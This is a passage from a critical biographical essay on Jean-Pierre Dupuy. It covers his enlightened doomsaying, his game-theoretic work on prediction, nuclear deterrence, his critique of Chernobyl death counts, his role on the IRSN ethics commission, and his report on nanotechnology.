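The essay opens *La Marque du sacré* (2008), where Dupuy draws these strands together. He argues that human action starts processes nobody can control, and that religion, tragedy and politics probably arose to keep such action within bounds. In his view, technology has weakened those restraints and cannot replace them, because it starts uncontrollable processes itself, now in nature too. Looking back, Dupuy says he studied the most abstract works of the human mind, from economics to cognitive science, with the single aim of finding the mark of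 the sacred hidden in them.

### The break with Rawls

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Dupuy stopped taking large parts of social and political philosophy seriously. In *Avions-nous oublié le mal ?* ("Had we forgotten evil?", 2002), he wrote that Rawls's theory of justice suited a possible world of reasonable zombies who knew nothing of tragedy. He called its peaceableness naive, pompous and sometimes ridiculous, and said that anyone who fails to see evil for what it is becomes its accomplice. Some colleagues have never forgiven what they call his "treason".

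This is a weak criticism of Rawls. He asked what just institutions would look like, and a terrorist attack does not show that his answer was wrong. Dupuy makes a better argument, about later generations, in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. Rawls gives priority to the worst off. If each generation is richer than the one before, the first is the worst off, yet it also has to save for the rest. Later generations cannot give anything back, which is awkward for a theory built on reciprocity. Rawls saw the difficulty and offered a remedy that Dupuy finds vague.

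Dupuy concludes that talk of duties to future people is futile, because we cannot take a personal interest in beings who may never exist. He thinks our duty is to ourselves, here and now, since the end of humanity would also destroy the meaning of everything that came before it.

### Why people do not believe what they know

The book that made his name, *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, also appeared in 2002. Some references give 2004, the date of the second edition. In much of the book, Dupuy argues against the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against grave and irreversible harm.

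Dupuy objects that supporters of the precautionary principle treat uncertainty as a gap in knowledge that research can fill. Ecosystems absorb damage until they cross a threshold, and by then a warning comes too late. In technical systems, the effects of small chance events can grow until the outcome looks inevitable, much as one of two identical social networks can come to dominate the other. And nobody can foresee events that depend on future discoveries.

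He also thinks probabilities leave out part of what matters morally. If two-thirds of the balls in an urn are black, betting on black is right even when a white one comes out. But we judge a drunk driver who skids over a crossing much more harshly if a child was on it. Dupuy believes humanity's choice of technology is like the driver's, and that we can judge it only once we know the outcome.

Dupuy's main complaint is that people know a disaster is coming but do not believe it, and that this disbelief, rather than uncertainty, stops them from acting. He cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 war had seemed to him both probable and impossible, and that once it broke out it seemed quite natural. He also cites an English researcher who found that communities acknowledge a danger only to the extent that they think it has a solution.

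These are examples rather than measurements, and there is a competing explanation for inaction. A government may fully believe the forecasts and still do nothing, because it gains by leaving the sacrifices to others. Changing how people think about time would not remove that incentive.

### The future as a menu and the future as fate

Dupuy traces the disbelief to the way we usually picture time, which he calls "occurring time". In this picture, the future is a tree of branches from which we choose, and no disaster on any branch is real yet. Shores explains in *Diabolical Diagramming* that drastic action never seems absolutely urgent because some branches bypass the catastrophe.

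In what Dupuy calls "projected time", people treat the disaster as fixed, imagine themselves after it and look back at the present. He illustrates this with a parable by the German philosopher Günther Anders. Noah, tired of giving warnings that nobody heeds, puts on mourning clothes and tells a crowd that they are the dead and they died tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and says, "Let me help you build an ark, so that it may become false."

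The carpenter's reply also shows the difficulty. Suppose a whole town believes a forecaster who must announce whether a flood will destroy it. If he announces the flood, people raise the dykes and the town survives. If he announces safety, they neglect the dykes and the flood destroys the town. He is wrong either way. If *f*(*x*) is what happens after announcement *x*, a true forecast requires *f*(*x*) = *x*, which is called a fixed point, and there is none in this case.

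Hopeful forecasts can close the loop by prompting people to fulfil them. Dupuy's favourite example is French economic planning under Pierre Massé, in which officials and industry agreed on a picture of the future that was attractive and credible enough for people to bring it about. Ordinary warnings, such as traffic reports, do not need to close the loop because they only describe what would happen if nobody acted. But a warning of this kind makes disaster just a possible future that people expect to avoid, so Dupuy wants a real prediction of what will happen.

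The most serious objection to the method is that it contradicts itself, because people who avoid the disaster cannot have been guided by a future that contained it. Dupuy himself calls this objection seemingly "prohibitive". He replies by adding "barring an accident" to the forecast that the disaster will drive people to prevent it. A small chance that prevention fails, ε, has to remain.

A simplified model shows what this achieves. Let *p* be the forecast probability of disaster. If *p* is above zero, people do everything they can to prevent the disaster, and a risk ε remains. If *p* is zero, they relax and the disaster is certain. The forecast *p* = ε therefore matches the risk that results from it. But if precautions worked perfectly, ε would be zero. Any positive forecast would then be too high, and a forecast of zero would still lead to disaster, so no forecast would match its result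 and the loop would not close.

Dupuy would not accept ε as an ordinary risk, because that would bring back the branches. He says the accident is part of the future, which he compares to a quantum system in two states at once, one with the disaster and one without. This is the most obscure part of his theory, and it may be unnecessary, because the model closes the loop with ordinary probabilities as long as people take a small risk seriously. Dupuy doubts that they do, but the comparison with physics gives them no new reason to take it seriously.

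A reader might also ask how anyone can believe in fate while knowing that it is a device. Dupuy compares this to reading a novel, when we know that the author could have ended the story differently but still feel that events had to happen as they did. He calls the method a ruse and says its aim is delay, because humanity can never make its self-destruction impossible but can keep postponing it, perhaps for ever.

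This separates him from the French "collapsologists" Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens, who present the collapse of industrial society as a scientific certainty. Dupuy thinks such certainty paralyses people. Declerck and Macraigne (2025), in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, argue that the dispute is largely a misunderstanding on both sides. They prefer an approach from French foresight studies that distinguishes an event from a situation. A slow decline would be awkward for Dupuy because it has no day after from which to look back, although he does describe the catastrophe as a series of thresholds and ruptures rather than a single event.

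### Free will and prediction

A fixed future seems to leave no room for free choice. Dupuy approaches the problem through the Master Argument of Diodorus Cronus, a Greek logician of about 300 BC, who showed that three plausible statements cannot all be true:

1. The past is fixed.
2. The impossible does not follow from the possible.
3. The future is open, so some things could happen that never will.

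Suppose no sea battle takes place tomorrow. The day after, its absence is part of the fixed past, so a battle on that date is impossible. By the second statement, it was never possible, which contradicts the third. Diodorus rejected the third statement and held that only what is or will be true is possible.

Dupuy agrees that in projected time, whatever never happens is impossible. But he adds that until a disaster happens, it may fail to happen, and once it happens, it has always been necessary. What was possible yesterday then depends on what people do today, which also seems to weaken the claim that whatever never happens is impossible.

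The idea is easier to follow in game theory. In Newcomb's problem, a player may take an opaque box alone or together with a box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if he foresaw that the player would take it alone. Some people take both boxes, because the money is already either there or not. Others take only the opaque box, because the predictor would have foreseen a decision to take both. They think the past would have been different if they had chosen differently, but not that their choice causes the past.

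In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014), Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy work out how players who reason like the one-boxers would behave towards each other. In one of their games, Peter can refuse to deal with Mary, which gives each of them 0, or trust her. If he trusts her, she can keep the bargain, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. Standard theory predicts that Peter will refuse, because Mary would cheat. But if both assume that Peter foresees her choice, cheating cannot be the outcome, because he would have foreseen it and refused. So Peter trusts Mary, she keeps the bargain, and both do better. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) describes this outcome as the only one "immune to its prediction", meaning that players who know it in advance still bring it about.

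Dupuy conjectured in 2000 that such an outcome always exists, that there is only one, and that no other would be better for everyone. Fourny and colleagues proved all three conjectures for finite games in which players take turns, can see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between two outcomes. But according to *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019), the corresponding equilibrium does not always exist when players choose strategies without seeing each other's moves.

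The proofs do not settle whether Mary should reason this way. Once Peter has trusted her, she can cheat and keep the 2. Fourny and colleagues accept that a player who thinks so is also rational, and say the two kinds of player make opposite assumptions about the past.

### Nuclear deterrence

A nuclear power is in a position like Mary's. It threatens to retaliate if attacked, but after an attack it would gain nothing by retaliating and might cause its own destruction, so a rational enemy should not believe the threat. Dupuy recalls in *Introduction for The War That Must Not Occur* that many strategists have concluded that deterrence works only if each side thinks the other irrational.

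Perfect deterrence fails in projected time too. If the threat always worked, retaliation would never happen, so it would be impossible and nobody would fear it. By Dupuy's reasoning in his 2005 talk, deterrence works only because it might fail. The false alarms and misunderstandings that have nearly started a nuclear war would then have helped keep the peace.

Evidence for this is hard to find. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within ten years a "mathematical certainty" unless the powers disarmed, yet no state has used the bomb in war since Nagasaki. Dupuy doubts that self-interest, luck or deterrence explains this. People often destroy themselves while pursuing their interests, and luck should have run out by now. Pure deterrence requires a state to leave itself open to attack, to show that it will not strike first, and armed forces have seldom agreed to that. Dupuy relies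 on abstract argument instead, so the long peace cannot confirm his theory.

Dupuy's rule for the war in Ukraine is to assume that the worst will happen and do everything to prevent it. This is reasonable advice for citizens and diplomats, but it could be disastrous for a commander, because one who thought war was bound to come would have a stronger reason to start it. Dupuy notes that nobody can tell whether an incoming missile is nuclear until it lands, and that Russian doctrine is to treat every such missile as nuclear and fire first. He describes such pre-emption as retaliation in advance. He calls the mere possession of nuclear weapons a moral abomination.

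### Later books

Futuribles' *DUPUY Jean-Pierre* credits Dupuy with about forty books in 13 languages. His 2002 book appeared in English twenty years later, translated by Malcolm DeBevoise and Mark Anspach, an anthropologist Dupuy had known at CREA.

| French edition | English edition |
|---|---|
| *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002) | *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022) |
| *Petite métaphysique des tsunamis* (2005) | *A Short Treatise on the Metaphysics of Tsunamis* (2015) |
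| *La Marque du sacré* (2008) | *The Mark of the Sacred* (2013) |
| *L'Avenir de l'économie* (2012) | *Economy and the Future* (2014) |
| *La Guerre qui ne peut pas avoir lieu* (2019) | *The War That Must Not Occur* (2023) |

*The War That Must Not Occur* won a Choice award for outstanding academic title in 2024. In April 2025 Dupuy published *Vertiges*, on the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, whom he has read since he was sixteen. He had planned it as a set of variations on Borges's favourite themes, including parallel universes, the illusion of time, violence and the sacred.

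## Public roles in nuclear safety and new technology, and honours

Dupuy called himself a "defrocked" polytechnician, but he stayed in the Corps des mines and rose to its highest grade. By 2003 he sat on the Conseil général des mines, a council of senior engineers that advised the government on industry and energy, according to the author's note in *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé* (Dupuy, 2003). He therefore criticized nuclear power and nanotechnology from inside the institutions that promoted and supervised them.

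### Return from Chernobyl

In August 2005 Dupuy attended a summer school in Ukraine on the consequences of the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 26 April 1986. The organisers had invited him to bring Chernobyl into his thinking about catastrophe. He spent a week in Kyiv and a day in the contaminated zone, including a few hours near the ruined reactor.

Back in Paris he read the official UN report by the Chernobyl Forum, which acknowledged 37 deaths so far and perhaps 4,000 in the end. People in Ukraine had told him of hundreds of thousands. The contrast scandalised him, and he wrote *Retour de Tchernobyl* ("Return from Chernobyl", 2006), subtitled "Diary of an angry man".

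Dupuy (2007), in *A catástrofe de Chernobyl vinte anos depois*, explains how experts arrive at such figures. They can count deaths among the first rescuers directly, because the doses were so high that the cause is certain. For people who received lower doses, researchers would normally compare the number of cancers with the number expected without the accident. Dupuy says nobody could do this properly after Chernobyl, because the firefighters, evacuees and "liquidators" (the soldiers and others who cleaned up the site, most of them under compulsion) had scattered across the Soviet Union. Experts had to rely on a model instead.

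The model assumes that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. If *N* people receive an average dose *d*, and each unit of dose adds a risk *k* of dying, then

expected deaths = *N* × *d* × *k*.

A tiny dose per person in a huge population can therefore cause as many deaths as a large dose per person in a small one. In a hypothetical example, fallout adds one chance in 10,000 of a fatal cancer for each of 100 million people. The model predicts 10,000 deaths. But if a quarter of these people would die of cancer anyway, the 10,000 would be hidden among 25 million other cancer deaths, and no doctor could say the accident killed any particular patient.

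Dupuy found that the UN report's estimate of 4,000 deaths covered only about 600,000 people: some 200,000 liquidators, 120,000 evacuees and 270,000 residents of the most contaminated areas. He put the number of liquidators alone at 600,000 to 800,000. The estimate did not cover the millions of people who received lower doses, and the public concluded that none of them would die.

In his 2008 essay, Dupuy connects this with the invisibility of evil, a theme he took from Illich. Visitors to the zone see empty villages still standing, and radiation has no taste or smell. Statistical invisibility is more insidious. Dupuy believes Chernobyl killed tens of thousands of people who cannot be named, and he calls it an "ethical crime" to conclude from this that they do not exist.

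Dupuy is right that anyone who trusts the model for 600,000 people needs a reason to drop it for everyone else. But his own estimate of tens of thousands of deaths is no more reliable than the model, which is very hard to check at low doses. Ordinary cancers would make it hard to tell whether these extra deaths had occurred at all.

Dupuy is less careful with what he heard in Kyiv. People there told him that about 15,000 of the 48,000 inhabitants of Pripyat, the town next to the plant, had died within six months of the evacuation. The deaths of almost a third of one town, concentrated in one city's hospitals, would have left names and records, so his argument about deaths that cannot be named does not explain why the official count left them out.

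Dupuy thinks the officials conceal the harm because they fear public panic far more than they fear their own machines, not because they are dishonest. He finds this especially worrying because fear can be a good adviser, an idea that also underlies enlightened doomsaying. He also complains that the industry learned nothing from Chernobyl, because it kept repeating that this was a Soviet accident and not a nuclear one.

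### Safety and secrecy

Dupuy could not simply reject nuclear power, because he was even more afraid of climate change and did not expect markets to leave enough fossil fuel in the ground. Henri Prévot, another senior engineer of the Corps des mines, had worked out a plan that relied heavily on nuclear power to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions to a third of their level in thirty or forty years. He calculated that France could do this alone, at moderate cost and without upheaval in people's lives. Dupuy praised the work for its exemplary rigour.

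After Chernobyl, Dupuy doubted that a country could make nuclear power safe while remaining open, democratic and just. He wrote that if safety required concealment and lies, the energy problem would have no solution unless people chose to fulfil themselves through something other than material development.

His evidence supports only part of this. He asked in the 2007 article whether lies were needed to preserve an "image of safety", and in the 2008 essay whether they were needed for safety itself. Concealing the number of deaths may protect the industry's reputation, but it does not make a reactor safer and probably makes it harder to learn from the accident. Some secrecy does serve safety, such as keeping the details of nuclear transports from saboteurs, but Dupuy objected to a different kind at Chernobyl.

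### The ethics commission at IRSN

In France, IRSN was the public institute meant to produce expertise on nuclear and radiation risk that the public could trust. Parliament created it in May 2001, and a decree set it up in February 2002. According to IRSN's *Annual Report 2010* (2011), it was to be independent of both the Atomic Energy Commission, which France had entrusted with nuclear research, and the companies that ran the plants. In 2010 it had 1,768 employees and spent €296.4 million, 43.3% of it on research.

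IRSN's independence needed monitoring because the institute assessed risks for the state and also worked for operators. The government had also cut its grant for 2011 and made up the difference with an annual contribution from the nuclear operators. According to IRSN's *Ethics commission (CED)*, the commission advises the institute's board on ethics policy and mediates when ethical problems arise. It also monitors how the institute applies the policy, particularly how it separates its appraisals for the state from those for operators.

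Dupuy was probably the commission's first chairman, though the evidence is indirect. A biographical note on the Brazilian site Arte Pensamento calls him the first president of the ethics committee of the French "high authority" for nuclear safety and protection. No French body had exactly that name. IRSN's commission is the closest match, but the phrase could also refer to the separate nuclear regulator, ASN.

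The note gives no dates. The commission's last activity report (IRSN, 2024) lists a member who had served since July 2009 and dates Françoise Roure's term as chair from April 2018. If Dupuy was the first chairman, he probably took office by 2009 and had certainly left by April 2018. It is unclear what opinions the commission issued under him.

The commission's work under Roure suggests what the job involved. In 2023 and 2024 it met fourteen times and issued four opinions, including one on how the institute should apply its ethics charter in an emergency. It also said in a public debate on new reactors that any decision about nuclear power must begin with the very long term. In February 2023 it publicly opposed the government's plan to dismantle IRSN.

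The government went ahead and merged IRSN with the regulator in January 2025 to form a new authority, ASNR, which ended the old commission. In September ASNR (2025) appointed its own seven-member ethics commission under Alain Dorison, a retired engineer of the Corps des mines, and kept only the environmental lawyer Alexandra Langlais from the old commission.

Dupuy's closeness to these institutions brought him criticism. In November 2011, eight months after the Fukushima disaster, the French essayist Bertrand Louart published *Jean-Pierre Dupuy, un catastrophiste bien mal éclairé*, roughly "a very poorly enlightened doomsayer". Louart argued that Dupuy in effect supported nuclear power. Dupuy does not appear to have answered him directly.

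The charge has some basis, because Dupuy took Prévot's nuclear plan seriously and a body that polices the ethics of nuclear experts takes the industry's existence for granted. But "pro-nuclear" is a strange label for someone who had accused the international nuclear lobby, led by the International Atomic Energy Agency, of scandalous concealment. In 2007 and 2008 he recommended neither building more reactors nor closing existing ones. Opponents who reject nuclear power on any terms could fairly object to that.

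### Nanotechnology

Dupuy's official work on new technology began earlier. Around 2000, after he stopped directing CREA, he founded a group at the École Polytechnique for research and intervention on science and ethics. He was still running it in 2011, according to the programme of Walls and Bridges, a series of public discussions in New York.

His main subject in those years was nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre. Governments spent about €3.5 billion on it in 2003, and this spending was growing by 40% a year. The United States spent €1,070 million, Japan €810 million and France €180 million.

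In February 2004 the *Annales des Mines*, a journal for engineers that seldom printed philosophy, published Dupuy's essay on how to judge this programme (Dupuy, 2004). On 15 November Dupuy and Roure, then an inspector general of posts and telecommunications, completed an official report, *Les nanotechnologies* (Dupuy and Roure, 2004). They wrote it for a joint section of the Conseil général des mines and the corresponding council for information technology.

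In the essay, Dupuy accuses scientists of doublespeak. They promise a revolution when they want money, he argues, but say they are only doing modest, ordinary science when critics ask about the dangers. His example is the treatment of the American engineer Eric Drexler, who had imagined molecular machines that copy themselves. Michel Lannoo, who ran the physics and mathematics department of the CNRS, had bought 25 copies of one of Drexler's books for his laboratory, yet mocking Drexler's ideas had become fashionable among French promoters of nanotechnology.

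Critics feared that such machines might multiply out of control and use up the carbon that living things need, a scenario known as "grey goo". Dupuy observes that anyone can dismiss the danger by denying that the machines are possible, even though the prospect of building them had helped to promote the research. He does not say that the scenario could happen.

He also thinks the whole debate is too narrow, because it is only about risks. For something to count as a risk, there must be a possible harm that people agree is bad, some estimate of how likely it is, and a population whose losses can be added up. The US National Science Foundation had predicted that nanotechnology would bring about a change of civilisation. Nobody can say whether that is good or bad, how likely it is, or how to total its effects on everyone. Dupuy and Roure therefore list five kinds of effect that risk analysis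 leaves out:

| Effects on | What might change |
|---|---|
| Power | A few firms could own the means of producing and reproducing life |
| Nature | If nature is only a machine, it no longer makes sense to speak of violating it |
| Knowledge | People come to know nature by remaking it, so discovery and invention are harder to tell apart |
| Ethics | People have far more to decide, but if they are machines too, it is unclear on what authority they decide |
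| Categories | The living, the non-living and the artificial begin to merge |

The blurring of discovery and invention already mattered in practice in 2004, because patent law depends on the distinction and courts were struggling to apply it to living things. The effect on ethics is more speculative. People who think the brain is a machine still make moral decisions, and Dupuy and Roure do not show that the belief makes this harder.

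The list shows what cost-benefit analysis misses, but it is less useful for making decisions. Dupuy and Roure admit that ethics committees lacked a method for judging such effects, and most of their advice is administrative. The most urgent of their thirteen recommendations were to coordinate the ministries and to create a body accountable for carrying out the policy. They also proposed an observatory, possibly a European one, to follow the economic, social and ethical effects. The French government adopted this proposal in its position for EU negotiations.

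### Engineers who give up control

The most original part of the essay is Dupuy's claim that the new engineers are not looking for mastery at all. He therefore thinks critics of technology have understood nothing when they say, as they often do, that Descartes's dream of making humans the masters of nature has gone wrong and that people must learn to master their own mastery.

Traditionally, an engineer begins with a specification and succeeds if the product meets it. The engineers Dupuy has in mind work from the bottom up. They set up a complex system, let it organise itself and then explore what it can do. They count it as a success when the result surprises them. Anyone who wants to make life must go further, because the essential capacity of life is to create something radically new in turn.

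Dupuy concludes that the engineer of tomorrow will be a sorcerer's apprentice on purpose, rather than through negligence or incompetence. In 2008 he supported this with a remark by the American technology writer Kevin Kelly that the power of a technology is proportional to its "out-of-controlness". The official report is milder, describing the engineer as at least as much an explorer as a builder, and does not mention the sorcerer's apprentice.

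Dupuy infers too quickly that a process that surprises its designers will also escape their control. A genetic algorithm, for example, varies candidate solutions at random and keeps the best. The results may surprise the programmer, who can still switch it off. A process becomes uncontrollable only if it can also spread or sustain itself, as an organism can outside a laboratory. Dupuy's claim is therefore plausible for artificial life but much weaker for the coatings, cosmetics and textiles that made up a good part of the nanotechnology industry.

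The two texts also differ on progress. In the essay, Dupuy criticises the headlong rush in which only more technology seems able to contain the unwanted effects of technology. Yet the report calls the development of nanotechnology inevitable, because nothing else will be able to get round problems such as climate change, ageing and pollution. Perhaps this was Roure's view, or a concession Dupuy made because the report was for the government. The practical difference was small, since even in the essay Dupuy thought a moratorium would have to be worldwide and hoped at best that studies of the effects would keep pace with the research.

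Dupuy uses artificial intelligence only as an example in this argument. He lists "distributed" AI, in which many programs interact, with robotics, genetic algorithms and artificial life among the fields that already worked in the new way. In a footnote he cites the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had warned in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species.

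Dupuy has written at length about how AI grew out of cybernetics, but he seems to have said little about it as a danger in its own right, even between 2023 and 2026. His Stanford page mentions synthetic biology and genome editing, but not AI.

### Honours and rank

Dupuy signed the November 2004 report as *ingénieur général des mines*, the highest grade in the Corps des mines. He later became an honorary member of the Conseil général des mines.

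He also belongs to the Académie des technologies, a French academy that grew out of the Academy of Sciences. He signed his nanotechnology essay as a member in February 2004, so that date is more reliable than the 2011 programme of Walls and Bridges, which describes him as "recently elected". By 2010 he was a member of the Académie catholique de France, an academy of Catholic intellectuals. The International Academy for Systems and Cybernetic Sciences has also made him an academician, although the year is uncertain.

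In 2011 he won the Roger Caillois prize, named after a French writer who wrote a well-known book on the sacred and helped introduce Borges to French readers. Dupuy shared Caillois's interest in both subjects.
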